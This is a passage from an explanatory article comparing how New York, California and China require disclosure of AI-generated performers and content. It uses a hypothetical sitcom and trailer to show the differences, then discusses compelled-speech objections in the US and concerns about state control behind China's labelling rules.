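New York's penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. For a large advertiser, bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* says the law doesn't expressly let individuals sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state attorney general. When the law took effect, a similar bill was pending in California, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman warns that a presidential executive order makes it unclear whether federal law will override such state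 laws.

### One sitcom and its trailer

Suppose a studio generates a 24-minute sitcom episode, makes a 30-second trailer from its scenes, and publishes both on a large video site available in China, California and New York.

| Place | Episode | Trailer |
|---|---|---|
| China | The studio declares its use of AI and the site adds a notice | The same, with a compulsory choice of label before publication |
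| California | A large toolmaker adds a hidden disclosure; from 2027 the site must show any provenance data that survives | The same |
| New York | No disclosure | No disclosure |

The episode is too long to count as a micro-drama in China. If the studio cut it into two 12-minute episodes, each would need its own notice and have to pass the review for its class. The studio could meet the labelling rules fairly easily by declaring its use of AI, but it might have to change the jokes to pass the review.

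Under California's Act, a toolmaker with fewer than a million monthly users has no duties. A clip made with a larger company's tool may still lose its metadata during editing, leaving the site with nothing to show unless it can read a watermark. The site's own rules could still require the studio to declare its use of AI, as YouTube's do.

In New York, the episode isn't an advertisement, and the trailer qualifies for the exception because its performers appear just as they do in the episode. But if the studio generated a critic to recommend the show, it should disclose that the critic is synthetic. The law firm Loeb & Loeb says that a synthetic performer who promotes a work without appearing in it may raise different questions.

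A studio like ModeLabs could also use a scene from its sitcom to attract business from fashion brands. The scene would then promote the studio's services rather than the show, so the exception might not apply. Loeb & Loeb adds that the law isn't limited to advertisers based in New York, so a British studio could be covered.

### Compelled speech in the United States

A mandatory label compels speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally protects against. Defenders of mandatory labels usually rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

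A notice that an actor is AI-generated is factual, but New York's argument is weaker on deception because its law applies even when nobody is misled. The bill's official justification, which the law firm MSK quotes, is that undisclosed synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative". That is a good reason to label a fake newsreader, but it has little to do with a generated model in a coat advertisement. A better argument would be that some customers want to know whether a real person has worn the coat.

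Comedy has stronger legal protection than advertising. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of an AI-assisted parody of Kamala Harris sued. The judge objected that the required label would have filled the screen of a video like the plaintiff's. New York avoids this problem by exempting creative works, and California's AI Transparency Act does so by letting users decide whether to add a visible label. A court would find it harder to rule on a state law that required only a small notice beside every AI-generated comedy.

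### Over-labelling and control in China

When more than 90% of new micro-dramas involve AI, viewers learn little from a label on each one. Labels may still help the minority who want to avoid AI, if platforms let them filter by label. The NRTA also wants platforms to create sections for live-action dramas, according to Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). These sections may be more useful, because they help viewers find the rarer kind of programme. The NRTA has an industrial motive too, since it regards live action as the main source of quality drama and wants to support it financially.

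A more serious objection is that labelling helps the state control speech. The metadata identifies the service that made a clip and includes a number for the clip, and toolmakers must keep logs when they supply clips without visible labels. Together, these records could help the authorities trace an anonymous satirist.

Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes an official of the internet regulator who gave a different purpose, which was to promote the healthy development of AI and protect people's rights and the public interest. This reply has some force, because the labelling measures apply equally to praise and criticism of the government, and the EU also requires machine-readable marks. The restrictions on opinion come mainly from other rules, such as the micro-drama order's ban on content that distorts "revolutionary culture" or mocks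 heroes and martyrs.

The authorities enforce both kinds of rule together. The September campaign against AI misuse also punished accounts that had used AI to rework the classic novels *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. China.com.cn reports that the accounts had overturned the characters' established personalities and invented crude, sensational plots. An "AI-generated" label would not have made these versions acceptable to the regulator, although comedians elsewhere often rework classics in this way.
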